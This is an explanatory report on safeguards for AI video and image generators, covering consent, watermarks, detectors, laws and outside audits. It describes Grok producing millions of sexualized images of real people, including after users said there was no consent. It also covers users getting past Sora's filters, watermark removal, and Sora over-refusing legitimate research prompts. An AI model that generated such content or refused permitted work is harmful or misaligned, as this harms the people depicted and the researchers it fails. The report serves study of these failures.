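OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes the controls available to cameo owners. Owners decided who could use their cameo and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included it, even another user's unpublished draft. This gave them much more control than one-time consent would have, but they could see a video only after someone had made it, and deleting it from Sora couldn't remove copies already saved elsewhere.

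#### Videos of the dead

Dead people can't record a cameo, and OpenAI's block on public figures didn't keep historical figures out of Sora 2. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter, Bernice King, called demeaning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) describes one in which King swears during a famous speech. OpenAI and King's estate announced in mid-October 2025 that the company had paused depictions of him. Other videos showed the actor Robin Williams, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), a post on a law journal's website.

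OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used. The company let estates ask for a person to be excluded. According to *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), it wasn't immediately clear how OpenAI would decide who counted as a public or historical figure, or whether each family would have to apply separately.

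Living people had to opt in before their faces could be used, but videos could show dead people unless someone objected. Relying on objections works best for people like King, whose estate has the money and staff to watch for misuse.

Two large talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, also opted their clients out that month, although OpenAI's published rule already required living people to opt in. United Talent Agency called the app "exploitation, not innovation". Some celebrities welcomed the app. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let people use his likeness, and they made videos of him causing a scene on an airplane and being stopped by police over a fake hit-and-run.

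#### Photographs of friends and family

On March 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that users could make videos from photographs of other people. The user had to attest that everyone in the photograph had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to those made with characters, and even stricter limits if anyone in the photograph looked young. Every shared video carried a watermark.

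The stricter limits made some sense, because the person in the photograph lacked most of the control that a character's owner had. OpenAI described no way for that person to learn that someone had uploaded the photograph, or to see the uploader's drafts. The person could report a video, but only after coming across it.

How well this worked is unknown. OpenAI announced the next day that it was closing the app (AP, 2026), and Sora shut down on April 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), OpenAI said it was closing Sora to narrow its focus and because the app was using a lot of scarce computing power.

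### Grok and the undressing of real people

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can happen when a service accepts photographs of anyone and does little to limit what users do with them. Grok has a public account on the social network X, where users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask for an altered version. Grok then posted the result publicly.

Use of this feature surged on December 31, 2025, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many showed real women whom users had asked Grok to undress or pose sexually. Their New York Times investigation and a separate one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate,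 a research and campaign group, estimated how many of the images were sexualized.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 |
| What it counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
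| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The two estimates differ partly because the Center counted more kinds of people. Its definition also included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total contains many images that were probably legal and some whose subjects may have consented.

The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The count doesn't fully support that description, because an image that is sexualized under the Center's definition isn't always illegal. Thousands of sexualized images of children would still be a serious failure, even if some were legal.

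These figures cover only what Grok's account posted on X. They exclude anything that users made privately in Grok's app, including videos. In 2025, xAI had added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to its video generator.

#### X's restrictions

X limited image generation on the site to paying users on January 8, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said it would no longer let anyone use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reports that X also blocked some functions in countries where the content is illegal.

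Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits also didn't apply to Grok's app or website. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualized images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). That is worse than accepting a false claim of consent, because these users had said there was none. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images of celebrities were still available on the platform.

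#### What regulators have done

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Some governments lifted their bans after xAI added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

The British and European cases have moved more slowly. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. On February 3 it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and later that month it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. By then it had not issued even provisional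 findings. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 to assess whether X properly examined and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports that X had to publish under the Digital Services Act and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision as of December 3.

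### Seedance and a voice made from a photograph

In February 2026, Pan Tianhong, a Chinese technology reviewer, reported that ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 had produced speech that closely resembled his own from a photo of him, without any recording of his voice. ByteDance suspended the feature. Version 2.5 blocked such requests in an August 2026 test.

Seedance may have trained on some of Pan's many online videos and learned to connect his face with his voice. If so, this would be unlikely to happen to someone who rarely appears in public. It would also mean that a service can't prevent voice cloning just by refusing to accept recordings, because a model could reproduce some people's voices from a photograph alone.

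### Why consent is hard to verify

A service can verify fairly well that a user is uploading her own face. It can ask her to record herself live and compare the recording with the picture, although a good enough deepfake might pass.

Checking the consent of someone other than the user is much harder, because the service has no contact with that person. A signed form could be forged, and the service wouldn't know whose signature to expect. It could ask for the person's email address, but the user could supply one of their own. A picture of five friends would need five checks. Sora's characters feature avoided most of these problems by requiring people to enroll themselves, which also meant that nobody without an account could appear.

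Someone who consents to appear in one generated video, such as a birthday greeting, hasn't consented to appear drunk or naked in another. OpenAI let the owners of characters set limits in advance, such as a ban on embarrassing situations, but a classifier then has to predict what would embarrass a particular person.

Asking users to tick a box confirming consent is easier than verifying it, but proves almost nothing. The clearest evidence comes from "nudifier" websites, which remove the clothes from people in photographs and often turn the result into explicit video. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the ten most-visited sites received more than 38 million visits in October, and that they seem to comply with the law mainly through checkboxes and warnings about consent.

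Mantzarlis and his co-author Benjamin Shultz tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight started to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the woman wasn't real, the test doesn't show whether any site would have rejected a real photograph. They therefore suggest that regulators get full access to how the sites process pictures, or set up a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated by real people.

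### Why private people are harder to protect

Suppose a man uploads a picture of a coworker and asks for a video of "this woman" dancing in her underwear. A name filter would miss the request because the prompt contains no name, and a filter for famous faces would miss it because she isn't famous. An age check would correctly pass her as an adult. To stop him, the service would have to restrict sexualized videos of all real people, ban uploads of anyone's picture, or require her verified consent.

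Celebrities are easier to list than private people because a company can collect their names and plenty of photographs. They also often have agents who complain when a filter fails. To protect private people in the same way, the company would need a database of ordinary people's faces, which would itself be a serious privacy risk. As with voices, a longer list would also produce more false matches.

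A model usually can't draw private people from their names because it has seen few or no pictures of them, as with the young actors in Creţu and colleagues' experiments. The danger to private people therefore comes mainly from uploads. OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to accept photographs of people other than the uploader affected them more than it affected celebrities, whose likenesses it still tried to block.

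Grok's victims included both groups. Some were actresses, musicians or influencers, but others appeared to be everyday users of X.

### What strict rules cost artists and satirists

A rule that blocks video of every real person also blocks a documentary about a dead scientist, a film-maker's test of a scene with her own actors, and a cartoonist's video of a president. Requiring consent instead would help the film-maker, whose actors can agree, but not the cartoonist, because few politicians will agree to be mocked and those who most deserve criticism may be the least likely to consent.

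Excluding public figures from generated video similarly gives them a veto over satire, which the law usually doesn't. Broadcasters and newspapers have long run satire without asking its targets for permission, subject to the law on defamation and privacy.

Bernice King disputes that the videos of her father deserved this kind of protection. She wrote that many of them "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness", and she noted that he had never held elected office. Her objection is understandable for a video that makes him swear, but a company that tried to separate worthwhile satire from foolishness would have to judge millions of videos on their merits, and classifiers already make mistakes on easier questions.

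Limits on content block fewer legitimate videos. A ban on sexualized videos of real people would have prevented most of the harm on Grok while still allowing nearly all political satire. It wouldn't stop videos of fake confessions or bribes. To address those, a service has to consider whether viewers might believe the video is real, which depends partly on where someone posts it.

### Finding fakes after publication

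Some fake videos will come from services with weak rules, or from models that people run on their own computers. At least two of the nudifier sites that Mantzarlis and Shultz examined sent photographs to a model labeled Qwen, whose weights Alibaba publishes. Safeguards that OpenAI and Google add to their own generators don't affect those sites, so platforms also need to find fakes that people upload.

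In October 2025, YouTube began offering its creators likeness detection, a tool that now also matches voices. A creator enrolls by showing identification and recording a short video of their face. YouTube then searches uploads for that face and shows the creator possible matches, which they can ask YouTube to remove.

The tool can match genuine clips of the creator as well as fakes, so the creator has to look through the results. It doesn't decide whether a video breaks the rules. Before removing a video, YouTube also considers whether it is parody or satire, which is better for satirists than blocking generation. The delay matters more for the victim of a sexual video, because people may watch and copy it before anyone reviews a removal request. The tool also can't find videos shared in private chats.

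To enroll for protection, a person has to give YouTube identification and a scan of their face. That may be reasonable for someone who already makes a living by appearing on camera, but it is a lot to ask of a teenager who has never posted a video.

### What the law requires

American, British and European laws now all cover intimate deepfakes, but they apply at different stages. In the US, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law targets publication, so it offers less protection against images that their maker keeps private.

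Bernice King noted that many American states let an estate control a dead person's likeness, in some cases for up to 100 years, to prevent unauthorized commercial use. These rights vary by state.

British law also covers creation. According to Ofcom, sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, was already illegal, including when AI made the image, and creating or requesting one has been illegal since February 6, 2026. Companies have narrower duties. Under the Online Safety Act, the rules on illegal content apply to AI output only when users share it with each other or find it through a search service. A man who makes a fake nude in a chatbot's app and doesn't share it may therefore be committing a crime that the company behind the chatbot has no duty under those rules to prevent. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms where such images do spread that they had only weeks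 left to put new measures in place.

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the generators themselves. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that make sexually explicit or intimate content of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban also covers general-purpose generators. The provisional agreement reached in May covered systems sold without reasonable safety measures as well as those built to make such content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures.

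The law requires consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A stranger ticking a box can hardly give that consent for the person shown. On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

The ban applies to realistic images of a person's intimate parts or of sexual activity. It might not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures, however humiliating they were for the women in them. The Commission's guidelines on interpreting the ban are still a draft, open for comments until January 8, 2027.

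## What do watermarks and origin records add?

Suppose a user asks a video generator for a flooded shopping street, and somebody later posts the clip with the caption "Manchester this morning." The clip contains nothing a content filter would normally block, such as violence, nudity or a real person, and the false caption didn't exist when the filter checked it. OpenAI said it marks Sora 2's videos partly because classifiers can't easily detect deception that depends on context. A mark can show a journalist or a platform that the footage came from a generator, but it doesn't stop anyone from writing a false caption, and it can't help when someone presents real footage of an old flood as new.

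### Four ways to trace a clip

| Tool | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Anyone watching | Editing software can remove it |
| Hidden watermark | Anyone with access to the right detector | Heavy editing can damage it |
| C2PA metadata | Anyone with software that reads it | Copies of the file often lose it |
| Search of the developer's past output | Usually only the developer | It covers only that developer's products |

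Sora's visible watermark moved around the picture, and on many videos it included the creator's name. C2PA metadata can hold more information, and its digital signature lets software check whether anyone has altered the record. But the record is stored alongside the picture and sound, not within them. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image*, Google's account of its hidden watermark, that metadata often gets lost by accident. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of whether a video is real.

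A developer can also compare a suspicious clip with what its own service has produced. OpenAI said its internal image and audio search could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", but gave no figure. The search can work on a copy that has lost its metadata. However, outsiders rely on the company to run it, and Sora's videos will keep circulating long after the app's closure.

### How a hidden watermark gets into a recording

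AudioSeal, a watermark for speech developed largely at Meta, uses two neural networks. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe the method. The first network takes a recording, *s*, and produces a very quiet sound of the same length, δ (delta). Adding the two gives the marked recording:

s_marked = s + δ

AudioSeal adds a small watermark value to each of the 16,000 numbers that represent a second of sound. If a number in the recording is 0.300 and the matching watermark value is 0.002, the number in the marked recording is 0.302.

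The second network, the detector, scores each of those numbers from 0 to 1 for the presence of the watermark. If the clip's average score is above a threshold, normally 0.5, the clip counts as marked.

San Roman and colleagues trained the two networks together on 4,500 hours of speech. They removed the watermark from random stretches of each recording so the detector would learn where it started and stopped. They also added noise and echoes, changed the speed and compressed the sound so the first network would learn to make watermarks that survive such changes. The detector could then locate a single marked second in a ten-second clip almost exactly. This precision is useful because a forger may need to change only one word of a genuine speech.

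The watermark also has to be inaudible. People usually can't hear a quiet sound if a louder one at a similar pitch covers it, so the researchers divided the sound into short moments and pitch ranges and calculated for each

l = loudness(δ) − loudness(s)

The training penalized the watermark most where *l* was highest, because listeners were most likely to notice it there. As a result, the watermark follows the speech and is masked by its louder parts. Listeners gave marked clips an average quality score of 77 out of 100, compared with 80 for the originals. The margin of error was about six points, so they may not have heard any difference.

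#### SynthID in pictures and video

Google's SynthID does much the same for images and video frames. One network changes an image *x* into a marked image *f*(*x*), and another looks for the mark. Google trains them to make as few detection errors as possible while keeping

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here *d* is the difference a person would perceive, and ε (epsilon) is the largest difference Google will accept. A larger ε allows a stronger mark that survives more editing, but viewers are more likely to see it. The mark can also carry a short hidden message, such as which model made the image, but longer messages are harder to recover after editing.

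During development, Google's team compared watermarked and unmarked images side by side and tried to pick out the watermarked ones. They wanted to be right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Logos and black-and-white pictures were difficult to watermark invisibly because they have little detail to hide a mark in.

Google adds its SynthID watermark to images and video frames after they are generated instead of building it into each generator, so one detector can cover all its models. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Google DeepMind also uses SynthID on Gemini Omni Flash's videos, though the model card doesn't specify whether the mark is in the picture, the sound or both. ElevenLabs, a speech company, has adopted SynthID for audio.

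### What survives editing, and at what cost

San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips after various edits.

| Edit | Marked clips detected | Unmarked clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| MP3 or AAC compression | 100% | 0% |
| Playing the clip 25% faster | 99% | 0% |
| Compression with a neural codec | 98% | 1% |
| The most damaging edit tested | 82% | 60% |
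| Average of all tests | 98% | 4% |

These results are too favorable, because the researchers chose the best detection threshold separately for each edit. A platform doesn't know how somebody has edited an upload, so it has to use one threshold for all uploads. Gowal and colleagues warn that tests that change the threshold can therefore be misleading.

A false-alarm rate of 4% would also be far too high for a large platform. Even at 0.1%, a service that checked a billion clips a day would wrongly flag about a million of them. San Roman and colleagues used that stricter rate in another test, where AudioSeal also had to identify which of 10,000 versions of a model had made each clip. Averaged over the same edits, it identified the right version for 56.4% of clips and the wrong one for 11.8%, which implies that it detected only about two-thirds of the marked clips. The clips were half as long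 as in the first test, which may have made detection harder. Still, a watermark that survives MP3 compression perfectly can go undetected in a large share of edited clips when the platform allows few false alarms.

The watermarks' own developers wrote both accounts. They tested one edit at a time or a chosen set of edits, whereas a popular video may pass through several apps that each crop or compress it again.

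#### Deliberate removal

People can deliberately remove hidden watermarks, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. San Roman and colleagues found that attackers who had a copy of AudioSeal's detector could defeat it most of the time without noticeably harming the sound. Attackers without a copy had to damage the sound much more to succeed. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the detector's weights secret.

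That makes it harder to let the public check for watermarks. Google's paper describes a verification service for trusted testers and suggests limiting how often anyone can query a detector. Such limits slow attackers, but also newsrooms with hundreds of clips to check.

An attacker can also forge a mark by adding it to a genuine recording. A politician recorded taking a bribe could then point to the watermark as proof that the recording was fake. Since tools like AudioSeal and SynthID add the mark in a separate step, someone who runs a published model on their own computer can skip that step.

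### Looking for signs of AI generation

Detectors of synthetic media look for traces that generators leave in pictures or sound, so they can in principle identify clips from developers that don't mark their outputs. But those traces vary from one generator to another, and ordinary processing can leave similar ones.

San Roman and colleagues showed this with a classifier trained to recognize speech from Voicebox. It told Voicebox's speech from original recordings without a mistake. They then ran the genuine recordings through a vocoder, a program that rebuilds sound from a compressed description of it. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, depending on how much of each test clip Voicebox had generated, and it called 11% to 19% of the genuine recordings fake. It had apparently learned to recognize the vocoder. AudioSeal made no mistakes in the same test, but the researchers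 had put its mark on every generated clip, which a scammer wouldn't do.

#### NVIDIA's video detector

In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA presented a detector meant to help newsrooms decide which clips need closer examination. It gives each frame a score from 0 (real) to 1 (synthetic) and combines the scores. NVIDIA reported accuracy of up to 92% on uncompressed video, falling to 87% when the video was compressed by 15% and 82% when it was compressed by 50%. The detector's model card, NVIDIA's *synthetic-video-detector* (2026), lists accuracy of 85.64% on an internal set of 4,000 videos.

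By September, the company was reporting much better results, with 99.3% accuracy for videos generated from text and 97.7% for those generated from an image. NVIDIA (2026) doesn't describe the test videos or say whether they were compressed, so it's unclear how much of the gain would hold for clips from social media.

The accuracy figure also doesn't show how often the detector flags real footage. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia brings synthetic video detection to enterprise AI platform*, NVIDIA says it designed the detector to be more likely to flag a real video than to miss a synthetic one, but it hasn't published either error rate. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, 50 of them synthetic, and the detector is right 87% of the time on both kinds. It would flag about 44 synthetic clips and 124 real ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The warnings could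 still save editors time, but they wouldn't be proof that a clip is synthetic.

New generators are another problem for detectors. The first version of NVIDIA's detector was trained on the output of only four generators, none of them a leading commercial system such as Veo or Sora. *Seeing the Unseen* (Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic-video detectors often struggle with generators they haven't encountered. *SynthForensics* (2026) likewise found failures among leading detectors on videos of people made by five text-to-video models.

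A watermark can show which company's service made a video, so an investigator who finds one knows whom to ask for the user's records. Even a perfect detector could usually show only that the video was synthetic.

#### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

Whether an image is AI-generated can affect how urgently child-abuse investigators need to look for a child. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announces a free classifier, released on November 16, 2026, that vetted organizations can use to find abuse images. The classifier gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. This signal can't show whether a real child was harmed, since offenders also use AI to make new images of known victims.

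OpenAI tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse, and human reviewers would see far fewer false alarms. At fal, a company that tested the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. These figures measure how well the classifier finds abuse, not how often it correctly recognizes an image as AI-generated. The classifier works on still images, so a service would have to apply it to video frame by frame.

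Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the publication of these test details. Platforms had relied on very few classifiers to detect unknown abuse material, and their makers had been reluctant to show how well the classifiers worked. OpenAI's model card (2026) also has a section on performance across demographic groups, which the company never published for Sora's under-18 classifier.

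### Labelling laws in China and the EU

China's labelling rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require AI services to add labels that people can see or hear, along with hidden labels in a file's metadata. Online platforms must check for those labels.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. This duty applied immediately to systems that came onto the market on or after August 2, 2026, while older systems had until December 2 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The European Commission had wanted to give older systems until February 2027, and the European Parliament only until November 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duty now covers both old and new systems. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide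 annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

Since August 2, companies that use AI have also had to label content that looks authentic but isn't, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. An ordinary viewer couldn't tell from a machine-readable mark alone that the flooded street was generated.

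The marking duty exempts tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the material, and systems the law authorizes for detecting or preventing crime. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) lists these exceptions and reports that Poland opened a national enforcement office on October 28. Marks must be effective, robust and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. But the EU is still writing the common technical standard, so in some cases companies don't yet know which marks will satisfy regulators.

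## How well do the measures hold outside the developer's own tests?

Most published error rates for video filters come from the companies that built them. Outsiders usually can't examine a company's filters separately, so they send requests to the whole service and look at what comes back. This approach is closer to what a user experiences, but it doesn't show which safeguard failed.

### False news from Sora 2

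NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested Sora 2 two weeks after its release by prompting it with 20 false claims that had recently spread online (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). NewsGuard left out claims about named public officials, because OpenAI had said Sora would refuse those, and reworded each rejected prompt up to twice. Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt.

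Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts. One video showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company would stop sponsoring the Super Bowl, although Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor it. Sora made videos of all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. It refused to make videos of two false medical claims and two false claims about political events, and Rubinson and Chomnalez couldn't tell why it rejected those four.

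Twenty claims is a small sample, so even if NewsGuard had picked them at random, the true success rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

OpenAI had reported that its filters blocked at least 95% of the harmful videos in each category it tested. NewsGuard's result doesn't contradict this, because none of those categories was false news. The closest was political persuasion that breaks OpenAI's rules, which wouldn't include a false story about an airline or a soft drink company.

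The results also changed from day to day. On October 10, 2025, Sora produced videos of a man resembling Ukraine's president, although OpenAI had barred videos of public figures. The same request failed on October 15 and 16. OpenAI may have fixed the filter, or the filter may have been inconsistent. Determined users get past filters, and RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) reports that some of Sora's users shared how they did it. Researchers also got Sora to make videos of mass shootings and bomb scares.

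The visible watermark gave limited protection. Rubinson and Chomnalez removed it with a free online tool in about four minutes. They also found three Sora videos that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying protesters and had drawn millions of views with the watermark still in place. Many viewers apparently didn't notice it or didn't know what it meant.

Asking a chatbot to check a video doesn't help much either. In a later test, NewsGuard showed three chatbots 20 Sora videos, with and without their watermarks. The Decoder reports that Grok failed to identify 95% of the test videos as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora.

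#### Refusing too much

Outside tests can also reveal over-refusal. *ICAT* (2026) tests whether video generators can predict physical hazards, using prompts based on real incidents. It required eight videos for each of 909 cases, or 7,272 from each service.

| Service | Requests sent | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 7,428 | 156 | 2.1% |
| Sora 2 | 12,538 | 5,266 | 42.0% |

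The researchers had a legitimate reason for these requests, so Sora's refusals made their work harder. The 42% figure probably overstates the share of cases Sora refused, because the researchers retried and reworded refused requests, and each new refusal added to the count. Still, OpenAI's own figures didn't reflect these refusals, because they covered only its output filters.

Veo's low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean it had weaker safeguards. Google's service rewrites every prompt, and the researchers couldn't turn this off. The rewriting may have made some requests milder and therefore less likely to be refused.

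An earlier Korean test of Veo 2, *AssurAI* (2025), found that extremely unsafe videos were rare, though some kinds of prompt produced riskier videos than others. AI models graded the videos, and nobody checked their grades against human judgments.

### Election images in 2026

The most detailed recent audit of false election material mainly provides evidence about still images and provides little direct evidence about video. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, between February and August 2026. Six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false election claims in writing. But every media-generation tool the center tested produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions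 of ineligible voters. The companies had evidently done more to prevent election disinformation in text than in pictures.

In October, the Brennan Center repeated its image tests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company, OpenAI. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on voting by mail that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini made more realistic images than before and had dropped its visible watermark but kept the hidden one. The other three generators had changed little.

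The tests also showed that one product can apply a rule unevenly. In the spring, a slower version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake Homeland Security memo without a watermark calling it fictional. A faster version removed the watermark when the researchers asked. By October, the slower version refused to make the memo at all, and the faster one drew a cartoon of it.

#### OpenAI's cartoons

The cartoon was part of a new policy. In October, OpenAI said ChatGPT would use a cartoon style for scenes of election interference and for images meant to discourage people from voting. This is a sensible compromise in principle. People can still use a drawing of someone burning ballots as satire, but it's less useful as false evidence because it can't pass for a photograph.

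Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, asked ChatGPT for a fake security-camera picture of someone dumping ballots and received a cartoon, but ChatGPT made it photorealistic when he asked. A CNET reporter who tried something similar with a different scene got a refusal. OpenAI's head of elections described the use of cartoons as "another layer of friction", but Pearl thought it added rather little.

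Gemini refused Pearl's request outright, even though the Brennan Center had just found Gemini more likely to make fakes. A single prompt is not enough to show which company is stricter.

The cartoon policy also has a narrow scope, and a false claim about a candidate's private life may not count as election interference under it. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

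In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that four image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases when tested with a list of 40 prompts. In another early test, NewsGuard got false images from Grok for 16 of 20 claims, from Midjourney for nine and from OpenAI's DALL-E for two. OpenAI's rate rose from 10% in that test to 80% in a later NewsGuard test. The two tests used different claims, so they don't prove that OpenAI's safeguards weakened, but they show no sign of steady improvement.

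### What video safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark tests several generators with the same prompts, which makes comparison fairer than a handful of prompts from a journalist. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first for video. It has 4,400 prompts in 12 categories, and more than half of the prompts came from real users of video generators. GPT-4 scored how unsafe each video was, using one frame per second. Sixty volunteers also watched the full videos, with at least three people judging each one.

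The table shows the share of videos that people judged unsafe. "Sequence" means harm that no single frame reveals.

| Generator | What its filters checked | Pornography | Gore | Sequence | Average, 12 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen2 | Finished video | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 40.9% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Prompt and finished video | 1.6% | 24.3% | 3.5% | 46.8% |
| Open-Sora | Nothing | 49.8% | 61.8% | 3.2% | 52.1% |
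| Pika | Prompt | 30.4% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 59.0% |

The two generators whose filters checked the finished video did far better on pornography and gore. Four models aren't enough to prove that the filters caused the difference, and Miao and colleagues thought Gen2's training might explain why its videos lacked blood. But the pattern supports checking the output as well as the prompt.

The low figures for sequences are misleading. Miao and colleagues concluded that three of the generators were too weak to produce a coherent harmful sequence, while Pika was capable enough to produce one. A low score on a safety benchmark can therefore mean that the model couldn't follow the request, and a more capable version may look more dangerous even if its developer hasn't removed any safeguard.

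#### Newer benchmarks

Later benchmarks added more kinds of input. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used text prompts, some openly harmful and others that only looked harmless. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired each prompt with a starting picture, each meant to be harmless alone. For example, a photograph of two rival candidates and the words "these two people are hugging" together depict an event that never happened. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) covered generators that also accept sound and video, and tested every combination of two or more kinds of input.

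| Benchmark | Requests | Grader | Safest generator | Least safe generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 4,400 | GPT-4 and volunteers | Gen2, 41% | Pika, 59% |
| Potter and colleagues | 780 | GPT-4o, ten frames a video | Nova Reel, 10% | Pika, 40% |
| Ma and colleagues | 392 | GPT-4o, several frames a video | Gen-3 Turbo, 17.1 points | CogVideoX, 44.5 points |
| Jiang and colleagues | 11,024 | Three experts | Seedance 2.0, 34% | LTX-2, 92% |

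The figures can't be compared between rows because each benchmark uses different requests. Ma and colleagues also report an average unsafety score from 0 to 100 instead of a share of videos.

In each of the three newer benchmarks, a commercial service was the safest, but not all commercial services did well. In Potter and colleagues' test, Pika did worse than all four generators with published weights. It refused only 3% of the requests, while Amazon's Nova Reel refused 63%.

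Ma and colleagues' results also show the problem with weak generators described earlier. Gen-3 Turbo was the safest of the five models they tested but scored lowest for quality, including how well it followed the prompt, while CogVideoX was the least safe and scored highest. All five models date from around 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to the safety of the models people use now.

#### How far graders agree with people

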